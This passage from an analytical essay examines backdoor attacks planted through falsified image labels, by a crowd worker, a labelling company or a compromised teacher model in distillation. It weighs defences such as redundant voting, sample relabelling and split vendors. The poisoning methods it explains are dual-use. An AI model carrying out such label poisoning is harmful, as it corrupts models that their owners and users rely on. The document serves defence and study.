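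The small loss of accuracy fits this explanation. The paper's default poisoning rate is 1%, but it is unclear whether this is 1% of the whole training set or of the part the attacker could see. In the first case, the attacker changed about 450 labels, the top tenth of the 4,500 accessible pictures outside the target class. About 9% of ordinary test pictures should then belong to other classes and show the feature as strongly as the relabelled pictures. If the backdoor had worked on all of them, accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points. The actual loss of 0.15 points suggests that it worked on fewer than 2% of them. In the second case, the attacker changed about 45 labels, so the same calculation applies to 0.9% of test pictures and suggests that the backdoor worked on roughly 17% of them. Both success rates are rough, since chance differences between two training runs could easily account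 for 0.15 points.

The result therefore points to a risk for an owner who gives each picture to only one worker and accepts redrawn pictures from strangers. It does not show that a worker with a tenth of the data can plant a backdoor triggered by unaltered photographs.

Redundant labelling would also have made this attack much harder. If the attacker had cast 10% of the votes in a project with three votes per image, they would have changed only about 13 of 450 targeted labels, or one or two of 45. Xu and colleagues report success with no fewer than 45 changed labels, and that was with full access. In their discussion of ethics, they recommend labelling and auditing by several parties, which fits these numbers.

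### A labelling company

Collecting several votes per picture protects a dataset's owner only if the attacker can't change the result. When a company labels the whole collection, its staff may well give each picture five votes, but the owner receives a single file of finished labels. Anyone at the company who can edit that file can give every trigger picture the false label, for a relabelled share of 100%. That person need not be in charge, and the other employees need not know.

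Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker is a labelling company. This attacker best fits the published experiments because the company sees all the pictures and can check that the false labels are consistent.

The remaining assumption is that nobody reviews the labels. The simplest review is for the owner to relabel a random sample of pictures. The table shows the expected number of falsified labels in a sample of 1,000. Honest labelling at ImageNet's error rate would add about three errors to the same sample.

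| Attack | Falsified labels in the collection | Expected in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner pixels, CIFAR-10 (Rong and colleagues) | About 2,250 of 50,000 | 45 |
| Missing traffic light, COCO (Chen and colleagues) | 1.5% of pictures | 15 |
| GCB, CIFAR-10, 1% rate (Xu and colleagues) | 450 of 50,000 | 9 |
| GCB, CIFAR-10, 0.1% rate (Xu and colleagues) | 45 of 50,000 | 0.9 |

An owner who finds 45 pictures of trucks, ships and dogs labelled "frog" will send the whole collection back. Fifteen pictures with a missing "traffic light" label are easier to excuse, because a distant light is easy to overlook and Lin and colleagues found that even experts often disagree about whether an object is present. To recognise the attack, the owner has to ask what the 15 pictures have in common. At the lowest rate, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains no falsified labels, and one or two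 would not stand out from honest mistakes.

Hiring a second company to label everything again is more expensive and much more effective. If that company is honest, its labels will differ from every falsified label, including all 45 in the last row. The owner then only has to check the images on which the two companies disagree.

A cheaper arrangement is to split the pictures at random between two companies. If one is malicious, half of the trigger pictures keep their true labels, so the idealised learner favours neither the rule nor the truth. The owner can also train a model on each company's share and compare them. The model trained on the malicious company's labels would classify cloudy trucks as frogs, while the other would classify them as trucks. Xu and colleagues recommend consistency checks across sources but do not test any.

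An owner who hires one company, checks only overall accuracy and never relabels a sample gives the attacker everything on the list. It is hard to establish how common such owners are, because the detailed public accounts of labelling come from research collections such as COCO and ImageNet, whose creators had reason to publish their methods. Those accounts may be a poor guide to how a business gets 50,000 pictures labelled by the end of the month.

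### A model that supplies the labels

An owner can also have an existing model label the pictures, as in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from the labels of a larger "teacher". A compromised teacher could do harm through its labels even though the owner holds the pictures.

For artificial triggers this is partly true. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, a conventional backdoor did not pass from teacher to student, because the teacher mislabels only pictures with the wave, and the student's training pictures don't contain it. FLIP's soft labels did transfer the backdoor, but they suit a particular set of pictures, so an attacker would need to know or receive the owner's pictures in advance. An ordinary teacher would also not produce such labels by itself.

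A natural trigger removes this obstacle. The owner's pictures already include cloudy trucks, and a teacher with a cloudy-day backdoor labels them "frog" when it labels the rest of the data. At the 90% natural success rate in the best CIFAR-10 result by Rong and colleagues, about 90% of the cloudy trucks in the student's training data would be labelled "frog", which should be enough for the student to learn the rule. None of the four attack papers tests this route, but the experiments have already shown that each step works separately.

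A labelling model fits the attack's assumptions better than any group of people could, because it labels every picture, applies its rule very consistently, and doesn't have to outvote other labellers. People often review automatic labels only when the model has low confidence. A model that has learned a backdoor well tends to be confident on the trigger pictures, so those labels would go through without review. Having three models vote helps only if they have different origins, since three models trained on the same falsified data would probably agree.

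The same problem can arise in a project that pays people to label pictures. Majority voting works because workers make their mistakes independently. If several of them paste the picture into the same AI tool and copy its answer, their votes amount to one vote. Suppose 60% of the votes come from workers who do this. By the earlier table, the tool decides 64.8% of the pictures in a three-vote project, and the owner gets the majority of human judgments they paid for only on the rest. Neither the workers nor the tool's maker need intend any harm, because a tool that confuses cloudy trucks with frogs by accident would have much the same effect as one that somebody had tampered with.

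### Has anyone done it?

There appears to be no documented case of a labeller, whether a crowd worker, a group or a company, planting a backdoor in a real model. Chen and colleagues point out that labelling companies may be untrustworthy, and Jha and colleagues that anyone can join a crowdsourcing platform anonymously. These arguments in the attack papers concern opportunity and are not evidence that anyone has tried.

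The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. An owner who discovered that a model misses traffic lights on busy streets would probably find some wrong labels, correct them, and blame careless work. Proving intent would require records of who labelled each picture, which Xu and colleagues recommend keeping.

Attacks may also be rare for ordinary reasons. A crowd worker paid per image may not know which company will use the labels or what the model is for, and so would gain little from a hidden rule they can't test or use. A labelling company knows its customer but would lose its business if the customer found out. The attacker with the clearest motive is probably someone who wants a particular model to fail and can get a job at the company that labels its data, or bribe someone there. Majority voting among that company's workers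 would not stop this attacker.
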